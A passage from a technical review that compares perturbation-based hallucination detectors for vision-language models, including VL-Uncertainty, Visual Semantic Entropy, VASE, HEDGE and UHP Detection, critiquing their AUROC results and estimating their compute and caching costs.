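Zhang and colleagues compared twelve image perturbations and concluded that the method works because it preserves meaning. The entry for blur in this comparison is the full method's score, so the other entries presumably include paraphrases too.

| Perturbation | Range of strengths | Labelled as preserving meaning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
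| Blur | radius 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes | 82.11% |
| Sharpening | degree 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes | 74.31% |
| Gaussian noise | scale 0.05 to 0.25 | Yes | 73.85% |
| Random black pixels | 5% to 25% | Yes | 73.85% |
| Brightness | factor 0.8 to 1.3 | Yes | 72.94% |
| Black and white pixels | Not stated | Yes | 72.02% |
| Contrast | factor 0.8 to 1.3 | Yes | 71.56% |
| Shifting | "reasonable ranges" | No | 72.02% |
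| Flipping | horizontal and vertical | No | 71.56% |
| Rotation | 10 to 40 degrees | No | 70.18% |
| Cropping | to between 95% and 75% | No | 67.43% |
| Erasing a square | side of 50 to 250 pixels | No | 64.68% |

The case is much weaker without blur. The other six perturbations labelled as preserving meaning average 73.1%, and the five labelled as changing it average 69.2%. Paraphrases alone, with the image unchanged, reached 74.31%, and none of the six did better. The two groups also overlap. Flipping the image did as well as adjusting its contrast. Cropping followed by blur, which Zhang and colleagues label as changing the meaning, reached 76.15%.

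Cropping and erasing, the edits most likely to remove what the question is about, did clearly worse than the rest. Their results are also evidence against the idea that any extra variety in the answers raises the score. However, the edits were not equally strong. A rotation of 40 degrees or a missing square 250 pixels wide is a much bigger change than a blur with a radius of 1.4.

The labels also don't predict which edits leave a model's answers intact. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) tested a version of LLaVA-1.5 that had been trained further to reduce hallucination. Small rotations and random crops harmed its performance less than Gaussian noise and masking did. The labels in the table imply that rotation and cropping would be disruptive and noise would be harmless.

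### One small perturbation instead of five rising ones

In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also perturb the image, but without the paraphrases or the rising strengths. They start from the problem that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In one of their examples, a VLM calls a bag a "pouch" in every sample, so semantic entropy is 0. When they perturb the image, the model also answers "bag" and "pocket".

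To test how general this is, they used VILP, a set of questions whose wording suggests an answer that the image contradicts, and selected those that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong. To measure how confidently the model represented each image, they converted its final internal state at every image token into a probability distribution over the vocabulary and averaged the entropies of these distributions. Semantic entropy was high for the fifth of images with the most uncertain representations and low for the fifth with the most confident ones, although all the answers were wrong. Adding noise to the confidently represented images raised semantic entropy by 0.16 on average, and by 0.09 when they repeated the test with Gemma 3, another open VLM. These increases are small, since ten answers of which only one differs in meaning have a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats.

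They object to paraphrases because rewording the question changes the answers more than perturbing the image does, so the score mostly reflects sensitivity to wording. They tested four VLMs on every combination of paraphrase and perturbed image, then clustered the answers by meaning. For each cluster, they calculated the share of answers that came from its most common paraphrase and the share that came from its most common image. For Qwen2.5-VL, the weighted averages were 54% for the paraphrase and 39% for the image, and the paraphrase share was higher in all four models.

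This shows that the wording has a strong influence, but changing it can still help find errors. Khan and Fu found that answers that stayed consistent across paraphrases were more reliable on OK-VQA. *UHP Detection* (2026) reports that some cases stay stable when the text is resampled but become inconsistent when the image changes, while others withstand changes to the image but fail on logically equivalent reasoning. A detector that perturbs only the image would miss the second kind. The paper therefore keeps several kinds of consistency separate and trains a small classifier to combine them.

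Ta and colleagues also give two reasons against rising strengths. The detector is supposed to measure uncertainty about the original image, and a heavily altered copy is in effect a different image. And because entropy counts all answers equally, an answer to the most distorted copy has as much influence as an answer to a nearly identical one. Their method, Visual Semantic Entropy, therefore uses one strength throughout:

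1. The VLM answers the original question by always choosing the most probable token.
2. The detector makes ten copies of the image and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 to each. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255.
3. The VLM answers the unchanged question once for each copy, at a temperature of 1.
4. The detector clusters the answers by meaning and picks the most central answer in each cluster as its prototype.
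5. The score is the expected distance in meaning between the prototypes of two clusters drawn at random: *u* = Σ *w*ⱼ*w*ₖ *d*(*p*ⱼ, *p*ₖ), summed over all ordered pairs of different clusters. Here *w*ⱼ is the share of answers in cluster *j*, *p*ⱼ is its prototype, and *d* is a distance that a language model estimates.

Suppose seven answers are "an umbrella" and three are "a cane", and the distance between them is 0.4. The score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.17. If the three had been "a dog", at a distance of 0.9, the score would be 0.38. Semantic entropy is 0.61 in both cases. Weighting by distance lowers the score when the answers differ only in detail, but it also makes the detector less sensitive to a hallucination that resembles the truth, such as a cane in place of an umbrella.

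### How Visual Semantic Entropy performs

Ta and colleagues report AUROCs, which do not depend on a threshold, for detecting incorrect answers. A-OKVQA, like OK-VQA, has questions that need outside knowledge.

| Benchmark | VLM | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.756 | 0.783 |
| A-OKVQA | Gemma 3 | 0.732 | 0.715 | 0.778 |
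| MM-Vet | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.716 | 0.659 | 0.781 |
| MM-Vet | Gemma 3 | 0.722 | 0.693 | 0.778 |
| OK-VQA | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.758 | 0.731 | 0.767 |
| OK-VQA | Gemma 3 | 0.703 | 0.702 | 0.715 |

On MM-Vet, VL-Uncertainty now scores lower than semantic entropy, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the reverse on the same 218 questions. The reversal could be due to the different VLMs or to chance, since an AUROC near 0.7 has a margin of error of about 0.07 with so few questions. But we would also expect it if VL-Uncertainty's earlier advantage came largely from flagging more answers.

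For these two VLMs, Visual Semantic Entropy clearly outperforms semantic entropy on A-OKVQA, but leads by only about 0.01 on OK-VQA. On VILP, where the images are meant to mislead, it raised the AUROC from 0.535 to 0.650 for Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 0.660 to 0.665 for Gemma 3. The effect depends so much on the model that it is hard to generalise to others.

The most informative test adds noise to the images but keeps the ordinary semantic entropy calculation. On the 1,145 questions of A-OKVQA, this raised the AUROC from 0.702 to 0.761 for Qwen2.5-VL, from 0.732 to 0.775 for Gemma 3 and from 0.747 to 0.788 for Qwen3-VL. Perturbing the images therefore improves detection here beyond what random sampling achieves alone. It accounts for most of the total gain over semantic entropy, and the rest comes from the new way of scoring the clusters.

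The evidence for keeping the perturbation small is less convincing. Ta and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the noise from 20 to 500. The best value was 20, the lowest they tried, but stronger noise reduced the AUROC only slightly. If the pixel values run from 0 to 255, noise at 500 would obscure most of the image. A score that works nearly as well with that much noise cannot depend much on fine visual ambiguity. It may instead reflect how easily the VLM can guess an answer from the question when the image is barely visible.

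Other results also weaken the link to meaning. Hiding random patches of the image, which can remove what the question is about, did slightly better than noise, with AUROCs of 0.793 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.783 for Gemma 3. These were the best results from several strengths, so they are somewhat inflated. Blur scored 0.749 and 0.782, and did not stand out as it had among the perturbations in VL-Uncertainty.

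Ta and colleagues also used a segmentation model to find the objects mentioned in the questions and answers, then added noise only inside or only outside those regions. The AUROC was 0.791 with noise inside the regions, 0.752 with noise outside them, and 0.783 with noise across the whole image. They take this as evidence that the score reflects ambiguity about the relevant objects. The whole-image figure matches their result for Qwen2.5-VL, where the same score reached 0.711 without noise. If this is the same model, however, adding noise only outside the objects gives more than half of the gain from whole-image noise.

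### Comparing perturbation with plain resampling

A detector's score can change even when the image is unchanged, because the VLM samples new answers each time. Wang and colleagues tested whether perturbation raises uncertainty by more than this. They calculated how often the score for an altered input was strictly higher than the score for the original. If perturbation had no effect, this rate would be below 50%, because ties count as no increase and are common with so few answers. The rate from resampling the same input is therefore a better baseline than 50%.

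They drew ten answers for each original input and ten for each altered one, and computed three scores based on disagreement. One measures overlap in wording, and the other two measure how strongly the answers imply or contradict each other. Their first reference compared two halves of the ten original answers, so it used only five answers at a time. They then drew ten new answers for each original input so that the reference also used ten at a time. A setting in this test is one type of perturbation applied to one of six sets of images with one of four VLMs. It counts as exceeding the reference when its 95% confidence interval lies above the reference's interval.

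| Type of change | Settings above the five-answer reference | Settings above the ten-answer reference | Above it whichever draw comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 117 of 168 | 112 of 168 | 95 of 168 |
| Question text | 61 of 120 | 61 of 120 | 51 of 120 |
| Match between image and question | 16 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

Uncertainty exceeds the matched reference in two-thirds of the image settings, so the increase is usually real. But most of these perturbations are too strong to count as meaning-preserving. The blurs have radii of 5 to 15 pixels, compared with at most 1.4 in VL-Uncertainty, and the noise has a standard deviation of 50 to 250, compared with 20 in Visual Semantic Entropy. The increase also depends on the type of perturbation, with Gaussian noise raising uncertainty above the five-answer reference in 22 of 24 settings and brightness changes in only 8 of 24.

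Mild changes had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues compressed the images slightly, cropped 2.5% from each side or changed the brightness by 10%, and made small changes to the questions. Across 900 inputs, the share of increases stayed within 0.02 of the reference for all four VLMs, while under stronger perturbations it was 0.11 to 0.20 above the reference. The consistency argument predicts this small effect of mild changes for a model that reads the images well. Mild edits may therefore give a detector little more information than asking the same question again. The noise that Ta and colleagues used may be strong enough to avoid this problem.

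An increase in uncertainty is useful only if it coincides with errors. For questions about the CLEVR scenes that the VLM had answered correctly before the perturbation, Wang and colleagues checked whether the increase identified the answers that became wrong. The median AUROC was 0.60. The uncertainty score on the altered image alone did better, at 0.69, so subtracting the original score discarded useful information.

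They also compared VL-Uncertainty with semantic entropy, using the same number of answers and the same sampling settings for both. Each method had to distinguish ordinary pairs of photographs and questions submitted by blind users from pairs with a poor image, a badly posed question or a mismatch between the two. VL-Uncertainty had the lower AUROC in 14 of 15 comparisons across five VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, though the differences were at most 0.08 and many were within the margin of error. An extra blur may reveal little about poor images in particular, because the photograph is often blurred already. This test measured how well the methods recognise difficult inputs, whereas Seifi and colleagues later retested VL-Uncertainty on twelve VLMs to measure how well it recognises wrong answers.

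## Comparing answers to clean and degraded images

VL-Uncertainty and Visual Semantic Entropy both treat a changed answer as a sign of hallucination. This makes sense as long as the altered image still shows what the question asks about. An evidence-removing perturbation, such as heavy noise, a blank image, or a grey square over the woman's hands and the umbrella, takes away what the answer should be based on. If the model still answers "an umbrella" when the square covers it, the answer must come from something other than the umbrella itself. If the answer changes, the model was probably using the part that is now hidden.

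| | Image slightly altered | Evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | The model may have been guessing | The model was using the image |
| Answer stays the same | The model may have read the image clearly | The model may be relying on a language prior |

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes comparing intact and degraded images as a way to estimate how much a model depends on visual input. A model can depend on the image and still answer incorrectly. For example, a model that mistakes an umbrella for a cane may well change its answer when a square covers the umbrella, because it was using the image but misreading it.

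An answer that stays the same when the image is degraded can also be correct. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) tests VLMs on questions whose answers are meant to conflict with common expectations, such as the colour of a pink dolphin. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave "pink" a high probability even with a blank image, so it would be right about the dolphin without using the image. If it is raining and only a curved handle is visible, "umbrella" is also a sensible inference from context. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* warns that suppressing a language prior can remove useful inferences when the image is ambiguous.

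A blank image is therefore a more direct test of whether an answer depends on the image than of whether it is correct. Chen and colleagues use one to check whether internal scores change with the image at all.

### When the evidence is only partly gone

It can be impossible to tell which column of the table applies when the degradation falls between a mild blur and a blank image, because a detector has no independent measure of how much evidence survived. Suppose a moderate blur reduces the umbrella to a dark stripe and the model's answer changes to "a cane". If the stripe still has enough detail to identify an umbrella, the change suggests that the model was guessing. If it doesn't, the change shows only that the model had been using the lost detail.

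Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, describe this as a dilemma for medical images. A weak perturbation preserves the clinical finding, but a model that relies on language priors may ignore the perturbation, while a strong one may erase the finding. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, they count VL-Uncertainty's blur, with radii up to 1.4, as strong because it can hide the fine signs of a collapsed lung. One reviewer replied that they had not validated this claim with model predictions or a study of human readers.

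There is little agreement on what counts as a weak perturbation. *To Agree or To Be Right?* (Aranya and Desai, 2026), which also studies medical images, uses a Gaussian blur of 3 as its weak perturbation and 15 as its strong one. These values are not directly comparable with those in other studies, because the same blur removes more detail from a small image than from a large one.

Even the strongest noise that Ta and colleagues tried only slightly lowered the AUROC of Visual Semantic Entropy, which treats disagreement between answers as a sign of error. We would expect a much larger drop if disagreement showed that the model was using the image properly once noise had removed the visual evidence. The drop may have been small because many of their questions can be answered from the text alone.

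### How VASE combines the two sets of answers

Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy (VASE) uses both weak and strong perturbations:

1. The VLM answers the question at a low temperature. This is the answer to be checked.
2. The detector applies weak transformations to the image, and the VLM answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1. These are the "clean" answers, although their images are slightly altered too.
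3. The detector distorts the image more heavily, and the VLM gives ten more answers.
4. An entailment classifier groups the answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy. This gives two distributions over the same clusters, *s* for the clean answers and *n* for the noisy ones.
5. The detector computes VASE = H(softmax(*s* + α(*s* − *n*))), where H is the entropy and α sets the weight of the difference between the distributions.

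Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Liao and colleagues interpret the difference *s* − *n* as the model's sensitivity to the image. This difference adds weight to answers that lose support when the image is distorted, but not to answers that a language prior produces with or without the distortion.

Suppose eight of the ten clean answers are "an umbrella" and two are "a cane", so *s* = (0.8, 0.2), and let α = 1. If the noisy answers split evenly, the sum inside the softmax is (1.1, −0.1), and the softmax gives (0.77, 0.23), whose entropy is 0.54. If the noisy answers split 8 to 2 like the clean ones, the sum is (0.8, 0.2), the softmax gives (0.65, 0.35) and the entropy is 0.65. The model whose answers change under the distortion gets the lower score, as Liao and colleagues intend.

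The formula can also do the opposite. The table gives the scores for these two cases and for three in which all the answers to the clean image agree, with each probability taken as a share of ten answers.

| Clean answers | Noisy answers | Semantic entropy | VASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 umbrella, 2 cane | 5 umbrella, 5 cane | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 8 umbrella, 2 cane | 8 umbrella, 2 cane | 0.50 | 0.65 |
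| 10 umbrella | 10 umbrella | 0 | 0 |
| 10 umbrella | 5 umbrella, 5 cane | 0 | 0.37 |
| 10 umbrella | 6 umbrella, 2 cane, 2 dog | 0 | 0.80 |

VASE gives a score of 0, the safest possible, to a model that answers "an umbrella" whatever the image shows. The highest score in the table goes to a model whose answers are consistent on the clean image but vary once the umbrella is no longer visible. Like plain semantic entropy, VASE therefore misses the clearest case of a language prior, an answer that never changes.

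The reversal comes from the softmax. With α = 1, its inputs lie between −1 and 2, so the most likely cluster is at most about 20 times as likely as any other. Any meaning that appears only in the noisy answers still receives some probability and raises the entropy. With two clusters, the score cannot fall below 0.19. VASE therefore depends partly on how many different meanings appear across all twenty answers, whichever image produced them.

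Aranya and Desai object to the softmax for a related reason. The values in *s* and *n* are already probabilities, and subtracting them can produce negative numbers, which aren't valid probabilities. They calculated the same difference for individual tokens on 30 radiology images and found negative entries in 98.6% of cases with LLaVA-1.5. This percentage doesn't apply to VASE, which works with a handful of semantic clusters rather than a whole vocabulary of tokens. Their alternative, L-VASE, subtracts the raw scores before the model converts them into probabilities. They use it to compare models and do not report how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. They also mention that heavy distortion sometimes makes a model less uncertain, which could happen if it gives a stock answer such as "normal".

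### How well VASE performs

Liao and colleagues tested VASE with two medical VLMs, CheXagent and LLaVA-Med, on two sets of open-ended radiology questions, MIMIC-Diff-VQA and VQA-RAD. VASE consistently outperformed semantic entropy, although one reviewer considered the improvement too small.

They also tested the parts of the method separately. Weak transformations alone lowered the AUROC by 0.002 compared with semantic entropy, and strong ones alone lowered it by 0.008. The subtraction without weak transformations raised it by 0.008, and the full method raised it by about 0.013. Perturbing the images did not help by itself, although it did in Ta and colleagues' experiments on everyday photographs. The benefit came from comparing the two sets of answers, but this requires twice as many answers, so some of the gain may come from the larger sample.

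One meta-reviewer recommended accepting the paper but questioned what the comparison measures. If the image encoder is robust to the distortion, as it ideally should be, the model will give similar answers for the clean and noisy images even though it is using the image. A small difference is therefore not evidence that the model is relying on a language prior.

Results from Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain*, give this objection some support. They compared the log-probabilities that four medical VLMs gave their answers when shown the real image and when shown a noisy one. The correlation was above 0.99 for three of the models and 0.94 for the fourth. But they describe the noise as rotation, cropping and blur, which sounds more like VASE's weak transformations than its heavy distortion. The noise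 could also have had a large effect despite the high correlation, since lowering every log-probability by the same amount would leave the correlation unchanged.

Asadi and colleagues propose a competing detector and use VASE as a baseline. Across 16 combinations of models and question sets, the average AUROC was 0.596 for VASE and 0.574 for semantic entropy, and VASE did better in 11. Both averages are much closer to 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing, than the results on everyday photographs are.

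The labels in these studies come from GREEN, a language model that grades radiology text against a reference. Asadi and colleagues follow Liao and colleagues' protocol and count any answer with less than a perfect grade as a hallucination, so an incomplete answer may count as one. Four of their 16 combinations use PathVQA, a set of pathology questions that Liao and colleagues left out because GREEN is trained on radiology and, in their view, does not generalise to other fields. Without PathVQA, the averages are 0.599 and 0.578, so VASE's advantage does not depend on it.

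A revised version of the VASE paper, *UniVRSE* (2026), extends the method from answering questions to writing medical reports.

### RadFlag and the HEDGE comparison

*RadFlag* (2024) introduced a simpler score for radiology reports. It samples more reports at a high temperature, without distorting the image, to find sentences that may be hallucinated. The only access it needs to the VLM is its temperature setting. For short answers, RadFlag is the share of sampled answers that disagree in meaning with the low-temperature answer. If seven of ten samples are "an umbrella" and three are "a cane", RadFlag is 0.3 when checking "an umbrella" and 0.7 when checking "a cane", while semantic entropy is 0.61 in both cases.

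*HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) compared all three scores on 451 radiology questions from VQA-RAD and 500 endoscopy questions from KvasirVQA-x1. It tested LLaVA-Med, Med-Gemma and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL, with ten clean and ten noisy answers per question. A language model labelled answers as hallucinated if they introduced false or contradictory information compared with the reference.

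They varied three other choices:

- Prompt. The VLM received one of four instructions about the length of its answer. These were a bare label, a short clinical phrase, a concise answer with no set form, and a single sentence.
- Clustering. They grouped answers either with an entailment classifier or by the similarity of their embeddings.
- Question text. The clustering step used the answer alone or the answer together with the question.

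Each score was therefore tested in 96 settings. The lowest AUROC was 0.522, for semantic entropy with Med-Gemma on the endoscopy questions, and the highest was 0.891, for VASE with Qwen2.5-VL on the same dataset. The table compares VASE with semantic entropy across all the settings.

| VLM | Settings where VASE is higher | Settings where semantic entropy is higher | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
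| Med-Gemma | 32 | 0 | +0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25 | 6 | +0.014 |
| LLaVA-Med | 13 | 19 | −0.003 |

Gautam and colleagues conclude that VASE is the most robust of the three, but they treat differences of 0.01 to 0.02 as possible noise, and VASE's average gain for Qwen2.5-VL is no larger than that. The 32 settings for each model share images and many answers, so they are far from independent. With LLaVA-Med on VQA-RAD, a pairing that Liao and colleagues also tested, semantic entropy did better than VASE in 12 of 16 settings. Under the open-form prompt with the question included and entailment clustering, semantic entropy scored 0.753 and VASE scored 0.725.

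The choice of prompt and clustering method often mattered more than the choice of score. For Qwen2.5-VL's one-label answers on VQA-RAD, with the question included, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.772 with entailment clustering and 0.651 with embeddings. For Med-Gemma's one-label answers on the endoscopy questions, embeddings did better, with an AUROC of 0.643 compared with 0.522 for entailment. Entailment did better for LLaVA-Med in every setting, even though Gautam and colleagues tuned the similarity threshold for embeddings to maximise AUROC and left the entailment classifier unchanged.

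Including the question can hide differences between short answers. "Is there a fracture? Yes" and "Is there a fracture? No" share most of their words, so their embeddings may be similar enough to fall into one cluster. Gautam and colleagues generally recommend keeping the question with one-label answers because "yes" means little without it, but removing it here raised the figure for Qwen2.5-VL from 0.651 to 0.778.

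Prompt wording had a similar effect. With entailment clustering and the question included, VASE's AUROC for Med-Gemma on the endoscopy questions was 0.531 with the bare-label prompt and 0.717 with the clinical-phrase prompt. For Qwen2.5-VL on VQA-RAD, the single-sentence prompt was the hardest in most settings. Changing the prompt also changes the answers and their errors, so the change in AUROC does not come from the detector alone.

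Comparing results across studies is even harder. Semantic entropy with entailment clustering scored between 0.73 and 0.75 for LLaVA-Med on the 451 VQA-RAD questions in HEDGE, but only 0.58 on the same questions in Asadi and colleagues' study. Differences in labels and prompts probably explain much of this gap, which is more than ten times the average difference between VASE and semantic entropy in HEDGE.

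### One formula with two interpretations

Gautam and colleagues use VASE's formula but interpret a changed answer in the opposite way. They argue that a reliable model should remain stable under small changes to the image and that hallucination appears as instability. They take the clean answers from the unaltered image and make the noisy images with fairly mild changes. They rotate the image by up to 10 degrees, shift and rescale it by up to 10%, adjust the colours slightly and add some noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the Gaussian part of the noise is close to the level Ta and colleagues chose as their small perturbation.

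When VASE is computed from only one clean and one noisy answer, it is 0 if the two have the same meaning and positive if they differ, so a change can only raise the hallucination score. The AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL on VQA-RAD was still between 0.59 and 0.75, depending on the prompt and clustering method. Changed answers were therefore more likely to be hallucinations, as the consistency argument predicts for mild perturbations.

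With more answers, the score can fall when support shifts between existing clusters, and it rises when the noisy answers introduce new meanings. HEDGE's results therefore support VASE as a detector but don't confirm Liao and colleagues' explanation that it works by suppressing language priors. Testing that explanation would require using images in which the evidence is clearly gone and checking whether VASE flags the answers that stay the same.

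### Keeping the patterns separate

A detector can avoid deciding in advance what a changed answer means by learning it from labelled examples. *UHP Detection* does this for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the question is "Is there a cat in the image?" After the VLM has answered, a small language model writes a statement that assumes the answer is yes ("There is a cat in the image") and one that assumes it is no ("There is no cat in the image"). The VLM then judges whether each statement is true under two kinds of change, which produces four groups of judgments:

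- the positive statement with altered images
- the negative statement with altered images
- paraphrases of the positive statement with the original image
- paraphrases of the negative statement with the original image

The altered images are meant to preserve the content, so the method does not test how a model answers when the visual evidence is gone. It adds a check for logical consistency. A model that accepts both "There is a cat" and "There is no cat" contradicts itself, even if it repeats both judgments every time.

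For each group, the detector calculates the share of judgments that agree with the original answer and the share of pairs of judgments that agree with each other. It also calculates how much the first share differs between every two groups. The resulting eight within-group features and six between-group features go to a small classifier trained separately for each VLM. The full version uses 30 VLM runs and three language model calls per question. Of the 30 runs, 28 judge both statements for each of ten altered images and four paraphrases. The smallest version uses ten VLM runs.

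The next table gives AUROCs on the AMBER and PhD benchmarks. The fourth column shows the best result among the eleven other baselines, which include token probabilities and comparisons of sampled answers.

| Benchmark | VLM | VL-Uncertainty | Best other baseline | UHP Detection, 10 runs | UHP Detection, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | InstructBLIP | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| AMBER | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
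| AMBER | InternVL | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| PhD | InstructBLIP | 0.59 | 0.63 | Not reported | 0.60 |
| PhD | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.62 | 0.74 | Not reported | 0.79 |
| PhD | InternVL | 0.69 | 0.64 | Not reported | 0.72 |

UHP Detection has a substantial lead on AMBER, and most of it remains with ten runs. On PhD its lead is smaller, and for InstructBLIP a measure based on token probabilities did better. Each test set has only 400 questions, so these AUROCs have a margin of error of roughly 0.06. The baselines had the same choice of eight classifier types, so the comparison does not favour UHP Detection merely because it is trained.

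On AMBER, InstructBLIP tended to be wrong when its judgments of the positive paraphrases agreed with its original answer but its judgments of the negative ones did not. In these cases, it accepted both the statement and its negation, or rejected both. A single consistency score can miss this pattern. If the model answers "yes" to every question, repeating the question would make it look reliable.

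When every judgment is either true or false, all fourteen features can be calculated from four numbers. The share of judgments that agree with the original answer also determines how many pairs agree with each other, and the differences between groups follow from the same shares. Yet adding the between-group differences raised the AUROC for InstructBLIP on AMBER from 0.62 to 0.78. These differences may have made the pattern easier for the classifier to learn, but such a large gain without new information also suggests that the result is sensitive to how the classifier is trained.

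The classifier performs less well on questions from a dataset it was not trained on. For Qwen2.5-VL, its AUROC on AMBER was 0.81 after training on PhD, compared with 0.84 after training on AMBER itself. When it was trained on AMBER instead of PhD, its AUROC on PhD fell from 0.79 to 0.68, below the best baseline's 0.74. An operator may therefore need labelled examples that resemble the questions users will ask.

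The benchmarks also count every wrong yes-or-no answer as a hallucination, even a "no" that only overlooks an object. According to the paper, the main obstacle to extending the method to captions is the need for reliable labels for each claim.

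## What repeated answers cost

HEDGE has a VLM generate 21 answers to check one. The answers can share some of the computation, but comparing them adds more, so the compute needed isn't exactly 21 times that of a single answer. The total depends mostly on how long the answers are and how many different images the model processes.

### Adding up the work

The computation for one question has five parts:

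cost = *m*(*E* + *P*) + *gLD* + *qR* + *kC*

- *E* is the cost of encoding an image and *P* is the cost of prefill. The model does both for each of *m* different images.
- *D* is the cost of writing one token, and the model writes *g* answers with an average of *L* tokens each.
- *R* is the cost of writing one paraphrase, and *q* is the number of paraphrases.
- *C* is the cost of checking whether one answer implies another, and *k* is the number of checks.

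VL-Uncertainty needs six generations, one from the original image and one from each of five blurred copies, plus five paraphrases from a small language model. The five sampled answers form ten pairs, and testing each pair in both directions takes up to 20 entailment checks.

HEDGE with *n* = 10 uses the answer being checked, ten more answers to the original image and one answer to each of ten distorted copies. That is 21 generations from 11 images. HEDGE needs no paraphrases, but comparing all 21 answers with each other takes up to 420 checks.

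We can estimate the VLM's share of the work by counting the tokens its decoder processes, because each token takes roughly the same number of calculations whether the decoder reads it during prefill or writes it. The number of image tokens varies widely. Of the three VLMs that Gautam and colleagues tested in HEDGE, Med-Gemma reduces every image to 256 tokens, LLaVA-Med produces 576 by dividing a 336-pixel square into 14-pixel squares, and Qwen2.5-VL's count varies with the image. *Visual Cache Reuse for Efficient Multimodal Inference* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single image can produce thousands of tokens.

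The figures in the table are based on 1,000 image tokens, 50 text tokens and a server that processes each different image only once. A one-word answer counts as 2 tokens, including the marker that ends it, and a 200-word caption counts as 270.

| | One answer | Ten more answers, same image | VL-Uncertainty | HEDGE, *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generations | 1 | 11 | 6 | 21 |
| Images encoded and prefilled | 1 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
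| Paraphrases | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Entailment checks, at most | 0 | 90 | 20 | 420 |
| VLM tokens, one-word answer | 1,052 | 1,072 | 6,312 | 11,592 |
| VLM tokens, 200-word caption | 1,320 | 4,020 | 7,920 | 17,220 |

For a one-word answer, prefill accounts for nearly all the computation, so generating ten more answers about the same image adds only 2%. VL-Uncertainty generates fewer answers but multiplies the computation by six. For a caption, ten extra answers triple the computation, VL-Uncertainty again multiplies it by six, and HEDGE multiplies it by 13.

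Token counts understate the time spent generating an answer, because each generated token needs its own forward pass. Gao and colleagues measured an average prefill time of 43.8 milliseconds for 2,000 tokens with Qwen3-VL-8B on two H100 processors. If each generated token then takes 10 milliseconds, a one-word answer adds 20 milliseconds and a caption adds 2.7 seconds. At these speeds, the extra prefills for altered images take up most of the model's time when answers are short and very little of it when they are long.

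Paraphrasing usually adds little computation, because the small language model processes only a short instruction and the question. But the model Zhang and colleagues used has 3 billion parameters and is larger than two of the ten VLMs they tested.

### Why an altered image costs more than another sample

During prefill, each layer of the decoder computes numbers called keys and values for every token. Later tokens use these in attention, so the server stores them instead of computing them again at each step. With prefix caching, the server also keeps them after the request has finished and reuses them for new requests that begin with the same tokens. If a detector then asks the same question about the same image ten times, only the first request needs a full prefill.

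Changing the image prevents the server from reusing its earlier computation for the image and everything after it. vLLM, a widely used open-source server, stores keys and values in blocks of tokens, according to its *prefix caching* documentation. It identifies each block by its tokens, the block before it and a hash of the image, a short code computed from the image's contents. A blurred copy has a different hash, so no block that contains part of the image will match, and neither will any block after it. *MPIC* (2025) points out that when the start of a query differs in this way, prefix caching recomputes everything except the system prompt.

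Earlier versions of vLLM identified blocks of stored results by their tokens alone. All images had the same placeholder tokens, so the server could mistakenly use one image's stored results for another (Red Hat, 2025). A perturbation detector running on such a server could have compared the original image with itself and found every answer consistent.

Rewording the question takes less compute than altering the image if the image comes first in the prompt, because the server can reuse the image's keys and values and process only the new wording. If the question comes first, the server can't reuse them, because the keys and values of the image tokens depend on the text before them. VL-Uncertainty changes both the image and the question, so neither order saves compute.

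Reuse saves less than the table suggests, because finding and moving the stored data takes time. For 8,000 input tokens, Gao and colleagues measured average prefill times of 138 milliseconds for a new image and 51 milliseconds for a cached one. At these speeds, prefill for VL-Uncertainty's six images would take 829 milliseconds of processing, compared with 394 milliseconds for six answers about the same image. For HEDGE, it would take about 2.0 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for 21 answers about the same image.

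Image encoding is usually the smaller part of the cost of a new image. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VLCache*, measured the time until the model produced its first token on a single H20 processor, with and without the encoding stage:

| Model | Image tokens | Full processing | Encoding skipped | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1,000 | 0.39 s | 0.29 s | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20,000 | 8.78 s | 7.57 s | 14% |
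| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1,000 | 0.77 s | 0.70 s | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20,000 | 20.28 s | 18.55 s | 9% |

On a personal computer, encoding alone can cause a noticeable delay. *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports 1.5 to 4 seconds per image, so VL-Uncertainty's five blurred copies would add 7.5 to 20 seconds if the computer encoded them one after another.

Gao and colleagues also developed a way to reuse stored results for images that are similar but not identical, such as two screenshots that differ in one table entry. This reduced prefill time by 45% at 8,000 tokens, but by only 12% at 2,000. Using it on the detector's slightly altered copies would interfere with the measurement, because after the first three layers it recomputes 30% of the image patches, reuses at most another 10% and hides the rest from the model. If the answer then changed, the cause could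 be the hidden patches instead of the blur. The method reuses only patches that are nearly uniform in both images, and Gaussian noise may leave few of these.

### Total work and waiting time

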